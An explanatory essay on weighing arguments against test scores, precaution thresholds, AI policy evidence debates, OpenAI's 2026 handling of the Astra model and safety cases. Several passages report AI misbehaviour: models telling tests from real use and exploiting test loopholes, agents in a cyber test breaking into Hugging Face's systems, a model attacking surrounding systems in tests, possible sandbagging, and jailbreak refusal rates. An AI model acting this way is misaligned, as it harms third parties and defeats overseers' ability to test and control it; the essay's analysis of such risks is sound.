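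An argument that a system cannot do a task lowers the prior odds that it can, and a high score then raises the odds. Both effects are limited because arguments and tests can be faulty.

### The chance that an argument is unsound

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out the limit on arguments for a different purpose. They were studying scientific reports that put a tiny probability on a catastrophe. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the report's argument is sound, then

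P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A).

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion. Suppose also that a reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

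One chance in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance that the report is seriously flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers, which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so serious flaws are probably more common than this estimate, although the rate may be lower in physics.

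They also discuss a 1999 calculation that put the risk of a particle collider in New York State turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter below two in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, far larger than the estimated risk. The safety case did have a gap. It relied partly on the Earth and the Moon having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but if such collisions usually destroyed planets, only people on a planet that had escaped would be there to ask. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, which is why the formula needs P(X | ¬A) as well as P(¬A).

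*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The physics may well give that number, but nobody can be that sure they made no mistake.

A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the report's estimate, but Ord and colleagues argue that this matters little when the estimate is one in a billion, because the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. When the estimate is 10%, a small chance of a flaw hardly matters in either direction.

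Impossibility arguments are the extreme case, because P(X | A) is zero. The probability that the system can do the task is then P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A), which is above zero unless the argument is certain to be sound or the system certainly couldn't do the task even if the argument were unsound. A sound argument needs a true bridging premise as well as a correct theorem, so an argument with a flawless proof may still have a 20% chance of being unsound.

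A second argument can reduce the remaining doubt if it does not share the weaknesses of the first. The physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate at once. In case that was wrong, they also argued that black holes dangerous to the Earth would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in 10,000.

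### A telepathy experiment with overwhelming statistics

The physicist Edwin Jaynes shows the matching limit on measurements in *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook on probability theory. In an experiment published in 1954, Gloria Stewart tried to guess cards by telepathy. Each guess had a 1 in 5 chance of being right, so in 37,100 attempts she should have got about 7,420 right, with a standard deviation of √(37,100 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 77. The researchers reported 9,410. That is only 25.4% instead of 20%, but it is 25.8 standard deviations above the expected number.

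Jaynes compared the hypothesis of pure chance with the hypothesis that she could guess 25.4% of cards by telepathy. The result is about 10¹³⁶ times more probable under the telepathy hypothesis. His prior for telepathy was around one in ten billion, but with a likelihood ratio that large, by Bayes's rule he would be practically certain that telepathy is real.

Jaynes remained unconvinced because the calculation leaves out other explanations for the report. The researchers might have made mistakes in their records, left out Mrs Stewart's bad days or invented the data, or she might have used a small mirror. He calls all of these "deception", including the innocent ones. Suppose their combined prior probability is one in a thousand, and that they were as likely as telepathy to produce the reported figures. The experiment then raises the probability of telepathy from one in ten billion to about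 one in ten million, and that of deception from one in a thousand to almost 100%.

In general, the likelihood ratio P(E | X)/P(E | ¬X) cannot exceed 1/P(E | ¬X), because P(E | X) cannot exceed 1. If a faulty test produces a high score 2% of the time when a system lacks the ability, a high score multiplies the odds that the system has it by at most 50, however many questions the test contains.

The same reasoning can lead people to reject something true. Jaynes recalls that educated people in Laplace's youth dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as folklore. They changed their minds after a fall at L'Aigle in France in 1803, which left fragments for scientists to study. Other researchers also disbelieved Jaynes and a colleague when they developed a signal-analysis method that was better than the usual one by orders of magnitude. Jaynes thought an improvement of 50% would have convinced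 everyone at once. The two won people over by giving away the program, so that doubters could try it on data of their own choosing. This made deception much less plausible, which further impressive results from the same two people would not have done.

### One argument and one score

Suppose someone argues that a certain AI system cannot draw up a nurses' rota that satisfies all the rules on rest and staffing. A reader thinks the argument is 95% likely to be sound. If it is unsound, she thinks there is a 50% chance that the system can do the task. Her prior probability that it can is therefore 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%.

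The system then scores highly on a test. She thinks a system with the ability would do so 80% of the time, since testers sometimes set a capable system up badly. Without the ability, it would do so 2% of the time, through a leaked answer or another flaw in the test. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.02 = 40, and the odds rise from 2.5 to 97.5 to about 1.03 to 1, a probability of 51%. The calculation is easier to follow with 10,000 imaginary cases:

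| | Cases | High scores |
|---|---|---|
| The argument is sound, so the system cannot do the task | 9,500 | 190 |
| The argument is unsound, and the system can do the task | 250 | 200 |
| The argument is unsound, but the system still cannot do the task | 250 | 5 |

In the table, 200 of the 395 high scores (51%) come from systems that can do the task. The argument is sound in 190 of those 395 cases, so a high score lowers the probability that it is sound from 95% to 48%. That is reason to be much less confident in the argument, even though nobody has found a mistake in it.

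Adding questions of the same kind barely changes the result, because the longer test has the same flaws. At best, the extra questions make a capable system certain to score highly, which raises the likelihood ratio from 40 to 50 and the probability from 51% to 56%.

A second test helps far more if its flaws are independent of the first one's. With the same 80% and 2%, another high score multiplies the odds by 40 again, and the probability rises to 98%. But if the same company wrote both tests from the same sources, a flaw in one makes a flaw in the other more likely. If a system that lacks the ability but scored high on the first test has a 50% chance of scoring high on the second, the second likelihood ratio is only 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and the probability rises to just 62%.

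### Neutrinos that seemed faster than light

In 2011, a theory proved more reliable than a precise measurement that contradicted it. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was sending neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, to detectors under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, 730 kilometres away. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam*, reported that the neutrinos arrived about 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have. According to the theory of relativity, they should have travelled very slightly slower than light.

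The measurement was careful. It used 16,111 neutrinos, the team knew the distance to within 20 centimetres, and two national measurement institutes had checked the link between the clocks. The statistical uncertainty was 6.9 nanoseconds and the estimated uncertainty from the equipment was 7.4 nanoseconds. Together they give √(6.9² + 7.4²), or about 10.1 nanoseconds, which put the result six standard deviations from the speed of light. Errors of the stated size would produce a deviation that large about twice in a billion experiments.

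Most physicists still expected to find a mistake, because relativity had passed a century of precise tests. The paper cites neutrinos from a star that astronomers saw explode in 1987, about 168,000 light years away. If those had outpaced light by the same proportion, they would have arrived about four years before the light, but they arrived only hours before it. (They had much less energy than CERN's, so it was still possible that only high-energy neutrinos travel faster than light.) If the prior probability is one in a million for faster-than-light neutrinos and one in a hundred for an unnoticed timing fault of the right size, the measurement raises the probability of faster-than-light neutrinos to only about one in 10,000.

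In November the team repeated the experiment with much shorter pulses of neutrinos, which made it clearer when each one had left. The neutrinos still seemed to arrive early. The new run removed one possible source of error but used the same timing equipment in Italy.

A later version of the paper describes two faults in that equipment. A badly connected optical cable delayed a clock signal by about 73 nanoseconds, which made the neutrinos appear to arrive early. A clock that ran slightly fast caused a smaller error, on average, in the opposite direction. Adam and colleagues dated the cable fault using old records of cosmic-ray particles that had passed through both OPERA and a neighbouring detector. The time difference between the two detectors jumped in August 2008 and returned to normal in December 2011, when someone reconnected the cable. The cable fault therefore affected the whole measurement.

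*Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS beam* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) reports a measurement from another detector in the same mountain. According to an account hosted by the Swiss university EPFL, the team timed only seven neutrinos, with a partly different timing system, and found no difference from the speed of light. Those seven were better evidence than OPERA's 16,111 because they didn't depend on the loose cable. In June, CERN (2012) announced that four experiments at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, now measured neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light.

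Physicists were right to doubt the result before anyone could identify the fault, because their prior for relativity rested on a huge number of measurements with many different instruments. The dispute was largely between one set of measurements and a much larger one. Arguments that AI systems cannot do something rarely have that kind of support, so a critic of an AI benchmark usually needs to identify a fault in it.

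### Kelvin's age of the Earth

The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had a precise argument that turned out to be wrong. In the 1860s he calculated the age of the Earth from how fast it was losing heat. He assumed that it had started as a uniformly hot ball and had cooled from the surface inwards, like a roast turkey in a freezer. The cool outer layer thickens with time, so the temperature rises less steeply with depth as the planet gets older. If the Earth started at temperature T above that of its surface, κ measures how easily heat spreads through rock, and G is the rise in temperature per unit of depth near the surface today, the age is

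t = T² / (πκG²).

Using a starting temperature of about 3,900°C and a rise of about 36°C per kilometre of depth, Kelvin calculated that the Earth was roughly 100 million years old. Allowing for uncertainty in the measurements, he gave a range of 24 to 400 million years. He had also calculated that the Sun could not have shone at its present rate for more than 100 million years, which must have made him more confident. He later lowered his estimate to about 20 million years.

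Most geologists thought this far too short for the changes they saw in the rocks, but they had no comparable calculation. They were right that the Earth was much older. Scientists now put its age at about 4.5 billion years, a figure they reached in the 20th century by measuring radioactive decay in rocks.

Ord and colleagues use Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age as an example of an argument that fails because the background theory is incomplete. They distinguish this from a bad model of the particular case and from a mistake in calculation. They give the usual explanation, that Kelvin could not have known that radioactivity heats the Earth from within. But England, Molnar and Richter (2007) show in *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* that radioactivity would hardly have changed his answer. In 100 million years, heat can escape by conduction only from the outer 100 kilometres or so,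 which contain a small fraction of the radioactive material.

Kelvin's real mistake was to assume in his model that the Earth's interior was rigid, so heat could reach the surface only by conduction. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry pointed out that rock which is rigid from day to day might flow over millions of years and carry heat upwards. If a solid layer 50 kilometres thick covered a fluid interior, the same surface measurements would fit an age of two or three billion years. Kelvin didn't accept this, and few others followed it up.

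His range of 24 to 400 million years reflected only his uncertainty about the numbers in the formula. Better numbers would not have helped him, since the same model still gives 24 to 96 million years with modern values. If he had allowed a 10% chance that the model was wrong, and even odds in that case that the Earth was over a billion years old, he would have given an age over a billion years a probability of at least 5%. The geologists' evidence could then have raised that probability further.

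The geologists did not have a good method either. England and colleagues note that the geologists' estimates were often at least as wrong as Kelvin's, and that earlier in the century many had treated the Earth's age as unlimited. Kelvin's criticism forced them to think about the age quantitatively. Their rougher evidence could cast doubt on his upper limit but could not establish the true age.

### When the inputs are guesses

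Many people will object that the numbers in such calculations are invented. Nobody can measure the probability that a new argument is sound, and it is even harder to say how likely its conclusion is to be false if the argument is unsound. Ord and colleagues admit this but think that even crude guesses are useful when the result changes by a factor of a thousand. They apply this to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion is right, the overall estimate is still about one in ten million.

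The answer in the rota example is less stable, because reasonable adjustments to the guesses change it a lot. The table shows the probability, given one high score, that the system can do the task. Each column uses a different rate at which a system without the ability would get such a score.

| Chance that the argument is sound | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 82% | 47% |
| 95% | 80% | 51% | 17% |
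| 99% | 45% | 17% | 4% |

The result of 51% is therefore no more reliable than the guesses behind it, but the calculation can still help people decide what to do next. In the middle column, a second high score on an independent test raises the probabilities to 99%, 98% and 89%, so people who disagreed strongly about the argument would mostly agree about the system. In the right-hand column they would still disagree, at 88%, 62% and 24%, so the most useful step there is to check the tests for flaws.

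A more technical objection is that the prior and the evidence are rarely independent. Someone who calls an argument 80% likely to be sound may already have lowered that figure because she heard about the high score. If she then multiplies the odds by 40, she counts the score twice. She can avoid this by writing down her estimate before she sees the result, but most people hear about the scores before they join a debate about AI. They can try to judge the argument as they would have before hearing them, though this is hard to do honestly.

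A critic who has always believed that AI tests leak their answers may make the opposite mistake, assigning a high probability to the test being flawed and then also counting that suspicion as a reason to believe the argument. The suspicion should affect only the likelihood ratio, because a flaw in the test is no reason to think that the system lacks the ability.

### Arguments the reader cannot judge

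The calculation starts from the reader's estimate of how likely the argument is to be sound, which usually depends on how convincing she finds it. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay first posted in 2013, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander doubts that, for most people on most subjects, finding an argument convincing is much evidence that it is sound. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around supposed catastrophes in the solar system, and found him obviously right. Then he found the rebuttals obviously right, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He got out of this cycle by reading other eccentric historians, whose theories seemed just as well proven but contradicted one another, so he knew that most of the arguments that had convinced him were wrong. He decided to accept what archaeology professors say and to ignore further arguments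 on the subject, however good they sound.

Alexander explains this with Bayes's rule. If false arguments convince him as often as true ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, and being convinced should not change his opinion. Suppose 1 in 10 unorthodox arguments in some field is sound. A specialist who is convinced by 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones has a likelihood ratio of 9, so an argument that convinces her has a 50% chance of being sound. An outsider who is convinced by 90% of the sound ones and 80% of the unsound ones has a ratio of only 1.125, so an argument that convinces him has an 11% chance of being sound.

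For a reader like the outsider, the 95% in the rota example would be far too high if it rested only on how persuasive the argument seemed. It would need other support, such as the judgement of disinterested specialists who had tried to find a mistake. Likewise, an outsider who cannot tell a leaky benchmark from a clean one learns little from a high score. For a similar reason, Alexander defends doctors who ignore exciting new studies, since many such studies are wrong and it is safer to wait until others have repeated and reviewed them.

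Alexander trusts his own reasoning in most matters and applies this rule mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. An outsider who ignores such arguments will miss the occasional one that is right. When Perry published his criticism of Kelvin, some biologists welcomed the conclusion while admitting that they could not follow the reasoning. They were right about the Earth, but they would probably have been just as pleased with a bad argument for the same conclusion. Alexander is glad that some people never learn to distrust arguments. They are more likely to fall for nonsense, but he thinks they are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong.

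## Who has to prove what before a decision

A claim can be worth acting on even if it is probably false. Suppose the supplier updates the hospital's letter-sorting program, and an engineer suspects that the new version overlooks urgent letters sent through the app. She has no proof and puts the probability at 5%. If she is right, the hospital can expect harm it values at £100,000. Having nurses reread every app letter until the next update would cost £3,000.

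A precaution that costs C is worth taking when

p × L > C,

where p is the probability of the harm it prevents and L is the size of that harm. In thousands of pounds, p × L is 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is more than 3. The hospital should pay for the rereading, although it will probably turn out to have been unnecessary. Dividing by L gives the threshold p > C/L, here 3%. The managers don't have to settle whether the engineer is right, only whether the probability is above 3%. (The earlier threshold for moving a letter to the urgent pile was C/(C + L), because there C was the harm of a mistake, which arises only if the letter is routine. The hospital pays for rereading either way.)

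The rule assumes the precaution prevents all the harm. If the nurses would prevent only half of it, rereading saves an expected £2,500, which is less than the £3,000 it costs. The rule is also easy to abuse when L is enormous. A one-in-a-million chance of a trillion-pound disaster would justify spending up to a million pounds, so anyone who can describe a big enough disaster can use the rule to justify almost any precaution. The people paying should ask why the probability is one in a million rather than one in a billion.

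### The evidence dilemma

Suppose the hospital could also first run a check that would show within a month whether the engineer is right. If no harm can occur in that month, the expected cost of waiting is the price of the check plus 0.05 × £3,000 = £150, since the hospital pays for rereading only if there is a fault. But if 80% of the harm would occur before the result arrived, waiting would have an expected cost of £4,000 in harm alone, which is worse than acting at once. A third option is to reread the letters for that month only, while the check runs. If this costs £1,000, the expected total is at most £1,150 plus the price of the check.

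Governments face the same choice with much larger stakes and poorer estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this the *evidence dilemma*. AI systems are quickly becoming more capable, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

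Some of that data may never be conclusive, since testers can seldom prove that a system lacks a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so developers may miss dangerous abilities before release. In 2025 several companies could not rule out through testing that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Although nobody had shown that the models would do so, the companies added safeguards because of the possibility, and still released the models.

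### How much evidence a law needs

Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that policy should help produce evidence faster. The best reason for their view is that bad rules do harm too. A law aimed at the wrong risk costs money, gives people false confidence and is hard to repeal. Even a plausible precaution can backfire, as when beta-carotene supplements increased lung cancer among people already at high risk of it.

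*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for the state's governor, argues that governments should not wait for a disaster before acting. It counts simulations and lessons from other industries as evidence, along with observed harm. It points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. The report favours testing before release, more disclosure by companies, monitoring for harm afterwards, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith.

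Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that evidence is irreplaceable but worry that governments may demand too much of it before regulating. Evidence tends to come last for harms that are new or hard to measure, so a high standard leads governments to systematically neglect them. Companies also hold much of the evidence and can choose what to disclose. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to begin with rules that bring evidence to light, such as model registration, independent risk assessments and incident reporting.

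The decision rule shows where the two sides differ. If C/L is 3% and a government acts only on risks it considers more likely than not, it wrongly ignores every risk between 3% and 50%. This is the worry about high standards of proof. But if C/L is actually 10%, a government that acts on a 5% risk does more harm than good. Bommasani and colleagues have reason to fear such mistakes, because legislators rarely know C in advance.

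Both papers recommend rules that produce evidence, so they differ less about what to do first than their titles suggest. Such rules impose a fairly small burden, so a small probability of serious harm is enough to justify them. Bans and licences are harder to judge because they impose a much larger burden. For these, I find the demand for strong evidence persuasive if governments can undo the harm later, but much less persuasive if they can't.

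### OpenAI's "cannot rule out"

OpenAI faced this choice in August 2026, before it released GPT-6 Astra. Its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules that it first published in 2023, sorts dangerous abilities into levels. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- without human help, it can find and exploit *zero-day* flaws, which the software's makers don't yet know about, in many well-protected real systems;
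- given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets.

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if the company has no plans to release it.

On 7 August, after a few days of testing, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored every use of it as an agent, and paused internal work on it that did not yet meet the stricter controls. On 1 September, more than three weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the finding that Astra does meet the threshold.

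The evidence had become much better in between. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that answers had leaked into training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. Successes like these are much stronger evidence than failures would have been. The finding still required judgement, because the first condition refers to "many" systems and OpenAI described attacks on only a few.

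Between the two announcements, OpenAI had not shown whether Astra was at the Critical level. If the company had kept its old controls until it had proof that Astra was, it would have run its most dangerous tests under the weakest protection. Testing could itself cause harm, as it had in July, when agents running one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in that incident.

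The precautions delayed training and required extra computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It also estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI was responding to the break-in as well as to Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards may also stop users' legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to cybersecurity.

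OpenAI published no estimate of p or L, so nobody outside the company can check its decision with the rule. But the pause was temporary and a serious attack might have done permanent damage, so even a fairly low probability of one could justify pausing.

After the September finding, OpenAI had to show that its safeguards were good enough before it could release the model. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a test that used tricks to get round its refusals, up from 59% for Sol. Other safeguards would have to stop the remaining 8.5%. In tests modelled on the break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. That is reassuring, but by the rule of three, even after 100 such tests without an attempt, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, and that limit would apply only to similar situations. OpenAI judged its own argument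 and concluded that the safeguards were sufficient.

### Safety cases

Other industries with dangerous technology require such arguments in writing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. After the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion killed 167 people in 1988, Britain made offshore operators submit a safety case for every installation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes requiring safety cases for the most advanced AI systems, in which developers would explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

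The simplest safety case for an AI system is an *inability argument*, according to which the system is safe because it could not do serious harm even if someone wanted it to. Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for one in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). The developer lists ways in which a model might contribute to a cyberattack, chooses practice tasks that stand in for each, and tests the model on them. Here is a simplified example with invented results:

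| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model cannot break into a well-protected system without expert help |
| Evidence | It failed in all 300 attempts at simpler break-ins |
| First assumption | A model that could do the real thing would succeed at some of the simpler tasks |
| Second assumption | The testers used prompts and tools as good as any attacker's |
| Third assumption | The model was not holding back |
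| Fourth assumption | Nobody will make it more capable after the tests |

Another 3,000 failures would not make any of these assumptions more secure. Developers have to test them separately, for example by giving an outside team a month to do better or by training the model on the tasks to see whether it improves. The second assumption is especially weak. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that testers cannot find everything that internet users will eventually get a model to do, so developers should set their thresholds low enough to allow for this.

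Suppose each of the four assumptions has an independent 95% chance of being true. The chance that all four are true is then about 81%. If the model can carry out the attack in a quarter of the remaining cases, the overall chance that it can do so is 0.19 × 0.25, or about 5%. If an attack would do 100 units of harm and adequate safeguards would cost the equivalent of 3 units, the developer should add the safeguards, even though its inability argument is probably right.

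Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. In its 7 August announcement, OpenAI effectively admitted that it could no longer make one for Astra at the Critical level. A developer in that position has to argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not misuse its abilities, and both are harder to show.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the requirement from release to training. OpenAI believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI admits that it is hard to make such a case as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

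Bu Shuqing summarises the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"). Once the training team has written its case, someone from another team looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If anyone later discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is to start the process of pausing every run that relies on it.

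The written dissent guards against a known failure of safety cases. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who drew up the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because the type had flown successfully for over 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork and missed serious dangers.

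A dissenter can more easily find weak steps in a case than dangers nobody has thought of. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's list but worries about relying on lists, and doubts that completing every item would show that a sufficiently advanced system is safe.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. OpenAI also engaged four outside organisations to examine its models and safeguards. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will assess, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert safeguards. OpenAI can ask Apollo to omit confidential information, but it cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz complains that the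 outside organisations still have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

### Fixing the threshold first

A sceptic may object that whoever assigns the burden of proof has already chosen the result. Suppose the evidence leaves a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. The company may release the model if critics must prove danger with 95% confidence, but not if the company must prove safety with the same confidence.

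*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) objects that AI companies have largely set their own risk thresholds, and calls for governments, academics and civil society to help decide what is safe enough. *What Should Be Done*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, criticises the US government's 2026 restrictions on new models. Because nobody, including the officials, seemed to know what a company would have to show, the essay predicted that the answer would always be "no" until the government had a standard.

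The usual reply is that people should set the threshold before they see the results. The hospital might decide to use the program for app letters only if it misplaces no more than 2 of 300 urgent letters in a trial. If the program then misplaces 5, a manager who has already announced the new service will be tempted to say that 5 is a small number. He may be right if nurses misplace 8. But the hospital should have counted the nurses' mistakes before the trial and based the limit on that count and the consequences of each kind of error.

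Many AI companies have adopted thresholds of this sort. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the policies it compares state conditions under which the developer will halt development or deployment. A threshold fixed in advance can still be a bad one. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, praises the idea of making development depend on test results "in a prespecified way". Its author later withdrew most of the praise for OpenAI's first version and hoped the company would lower its thresholds.

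Astra is a fairly good example of the method, because OpenAI had written down its definition of Critical before it tested the model. But the definition included the vague words "many" and "hardened", which OpenAI interpreted itself. The company can also rewrite the framework, and said in August that it would. New evidence may be a good reason to change a threshold, but if a developer relaxes one after a model has crossed it, the new threshold should apply only to later models.

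In late November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits for the whole industry. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that developers would agree not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. He would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, with lower values being better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) adds that OpenAI sees common standards as a way for developers to be cautious without falling behind rivals.

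Perplexity is easy to compute, but using it as a limit assumes that it tracks what makes a model dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. Perplexity measures text prediction and may not capture these improvements. OpenAI would use other tests as well. The proposal is also too incomplete to serve as a threshold. Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be, and according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he left open what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it and who would verify it. Until developers agree on these points, they can choose the limit after they know which models it would stop.
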